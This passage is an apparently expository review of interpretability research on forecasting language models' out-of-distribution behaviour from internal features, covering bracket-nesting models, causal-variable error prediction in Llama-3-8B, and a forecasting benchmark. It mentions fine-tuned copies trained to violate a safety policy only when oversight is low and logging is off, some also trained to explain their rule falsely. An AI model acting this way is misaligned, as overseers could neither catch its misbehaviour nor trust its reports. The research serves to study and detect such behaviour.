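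This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. When the researchers classified heads on familiar strings, as they did for their forecast, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The result shows that a pattern can be associated with a rule while working against it, but does not show that most of the heads used for the forecast worked against the rule.

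Ablation on familiar data would also have been misleading, because it reduced accuracy on that data by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A model may have several ways to get familiar cases right, so losing one makes little difference until an unusual case depends on it.

Some models followed neither rule. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 accepted a new string if its first bracket was an opening one. This shortcut would be right only 75% of the time on familiar strings, so the models could not have been using it there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that was useful early in training but that the model later learned to suppress on familiar inputs only. Other one-layer models seemed to use the shortcut for a time before they settled on counting.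 None of the one-layer models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded mechanisms, used it at the end of training. The researchers inferred the circuit from this behaviour and did not isolate it. None of the one-layer models had a hierarchical head, so checking for one could not distinguish the models that used the shortcut from those that counted.

If larger models have similar leftovers, a model could behave well in every familiar test and still have an older tendency that reappears in a new situation. The tests might not reveal this tendency, even if combined with an ablation on familiar prompts.

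The second experiment used 79 larger models (about 19 million parameters) that turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the right output begins "Does my unicorn move". A model could get this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary, "doesn't", belongs to the clause about singing. The researchers looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences.

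Such a head was present in 59 of the 79 models, and 76% of these 59 mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences. The head was only a modest sign of the rule, because the published figures imply that predicting the rule for every model would be right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% when predicting from the head. Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than a percentage point on average, so the models did not seem to need them.

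### Predicting errors from causal variables

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the features with a causal role are the most reliable predictors. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to predict whether its answer to a given prompt was correct. The five tasks were to pick out the name that is not repeated in a sentence, judge whether a price lies in a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

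For each task, the researchers started from an algorithm that earlier research had proposed. In the algorithm for naming a city's country, the model first retrieves the country and then writes it down. They searched for the part of the activations that holds this causal variable, the retrieved country, using the kind of test that Geiger and colleagues describe. If copying that part from a prompt about Lima into a prompt about Oslo makes the model answer "Peru", it probably holds the country.

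Counterfactual simulation uses this variable to check a new answer. Suppose the model answers "Peru" to an unusual prompt. The researchers copy the variable from that prompt into k familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and count how often the output becomes "Peru":

score = (number of prompts whose output becomes "Peru") / k

A score of 9 out of 10 suggests that the model reached its answer in the usual way, by retrieving a country. A score of 2 out of 10 suggests that something else in the unusual prompt produced the answer, perhaps an example that mentioned Peru, so the method predicts an error.

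Value probing is cheaper. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

score = maxᵢ P(value = i | activation)

If the classifier gives Peru a probability of 0.97, the method predicts a correct answer. If it gives Peru 0.40 and Chile 0.35, the activation lies between the usual values, and an error is more likely.

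On familiar prompts, ordinary methods were often as good as those that used the mechanism. A probe fitted to past right and wrong answers reached an AUC of 0.955 on the price task, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol or the language of the names. The table gives the AUC for six of their ten changes. For the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its own output), the table gives the best of four versions, which favours this baseline.

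| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| City's country, unhelpful examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
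| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over prior baselines. Value probing was much less consistent. An ordinary probe also did better on the causal variables, scoring 0.693 rather than 0.627 on the price task and 0.806 rather than 0.607 on the name task, so the causal role of the features seems to matter as well as the method.

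The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew as the prompts became less familiar. In one version of the country task, the prompt gave two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and its confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the best confidence measure scored only 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. If the methods had been compared only on mild changes, the internal evidence would have appeared to add nothing.

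A variable can have a causal role without being useful for prediction. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output when the researchers replaced them, yet were poor predictors of errors, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. The method also requires researchers to know an algorithm for the task. On the multiple-choice questions, which range from algebra to law, they knew only how the model selects an option, and the gain was small. And because the activations come from the new prompt itself, these methods assess an answer that the model is already producing, so a developer can't use them to find out in advance which situations will cause errors.

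### When the cause matters

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compared many models and predicted a general tendency of each. Across models, a by-product of learning a rule can be a good sign that a model has learned it, as long as training usually produces both. Similarly, stained fingers predict lung disease across a population because smoking causes both, even though the stains don't cause the disease.

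Huang and colleagues compared many prompts given to one model and predicted whether each answer was correct. When the prompts change, a variable that the model uses to produce its answers is more likely to still predict whether they are correct than a feature that merely accompanied correct answers on familiar prompts.

By-products are therefore least reliable when the process that links them to the behaviour changes. A forecast about a new model is at risk if that model was trained with a different method. The hierarchical heads became less predictive when the researchers held out a whole training setting. A persona vector that tracks misalignment in one set of fine-tuned models could fail on another set for the same reason. Evidence that the vector has a causal role would only partly reduce this risk, because the effects of ablating a direction also vary between models.

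### Forecasting as a test of interpretability

Researchers usually judge an explanation of a network by whether interventions on it have the expected effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends evaluating methods for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, but does not include accuracy in forecasting new behaviour. In contrast, Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that claims about a network's internals should be predictive as well as falsifiable and reproducible. They suggest studying a model on ordinary inputs to predict which unusual inputs will cause problems, then testing the model on those inputs before release.

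Zhong and colleagues built a test of this kind with a known right answer. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma 2 2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. For example, a model might agree to violate a safety policy only when oversight was low and logging was off. Some copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and the rest learned no explanation.

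A forecaster made from two OpenAI models received ten of a copy's decisions and predicted 90 others. In some conditions it also received one kind of internal evidence about the same ten. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of a simple program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions.

| Evidence in addition to ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
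|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None (vote among decision trees) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would shift if its representation of each fact changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refined version of this method. Both improved the forecasts. SAE features and circuit tracing, which follows influence from one feature to another through the network, did not reliably improve them. A truthful explanation helped more than any internal method, but a false one made the forecasts slightly worse.

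Zhong and colleagues investigated why some methods failed. They controlled for other factors and measured how much of the remaining variation in each method's scores was explained by whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule. The share was about 56% for relevance patching and at most about 2% for SAE features. The SAE features mostly reflected the prompt's topic and had little to do with which facts the model used to decide. A probe that detects a morally charged subject could have the same weakness if researchers use it to predict a moral choice.

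The gains from relevance patching look smaller when compared with the vote among decision trees, which used only behaviour. The vote came within 2.6 points of relevance patching when there was no explanation and within 0.2 points when the explanation was false. It had an advantage because it was given the form of the rules, which nobody knows for a real model's values. Still, it shows that a method that improves on one behavioural method may not improve on the best one.

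Internal evidence helped most when there were few decisions to learn from. With only three, relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points where explanations were absent or false. The advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew, so a developer who can query a model thousands of times may gain little from internal evidence.

A competition now applies a similar test to much stronger models. In the proposal for the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change, such as renaming the variables or adding a distraction. They must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change. When the organisers rephrased one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy on it fell from 100% to 60%.

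The website of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* lists a submission deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. In preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, though the sample was small. Entrants may combine activations, token probabilities and other behavioural measures however they like, so a high score will not be enough to show that activations helped. The organisers would have to compare the best entry with the best one that used no activations.

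### From correct answers to values

A model's preferences usually cannot be marked right or wrong in the way that its answer to a mathematics problem or its classification of a bracket string can. A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by predicting consistency, as in the mathematics competition. For example, the forecaster could predict whether a model that tells an investor an unwelcome truth will still do so when the investor is angry or has authority over it. Researchers can check this prediction without deciding what the model ought to value.

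The algorithm that Huang and colleagues needed is harder to replace, because nobody has written one down for honesty. Their Harry Potter task is the closest to a value, since it concerns whether the model follows a rule of conduct. On that task, counterfactual simulation had no clear advantage over the model's confidence. It did worse for longer passages and only slightly better for rephrased questions.

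The approach of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues needs many models that behave alike in tests and differently elsewhere. Most organisations can't train hundreds of large models from scratch, but they can fine-tune hundreds of copies of one model, as Zhong and colleagues did. However, a value installed by brief fine-tuning may leave different traces from one that develops over a whole training run. If so, a sign that works on the copies may fail on the model whose behaviour we want to forecast.

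Huang and colleagues tested their methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which creates a further problem when the behaviour to be forecast is rare. A monitor might catch 90% of harmful replies and raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. If only one reply in 10,000 were harmful, a million replies would include 100 harmful ones. The monitor would catch 90 of them but raise almost 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 500 would be correct.

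Counterfactual simulation and value probing have the advantage that a developer could set them up without having seen a failure, because they learn only from cases where the model behaved correctly. The developer would still need examples of the rare behaviour to measure how often these methods miss it, and to show that they detect it better than a monitor that reads only the model's output.
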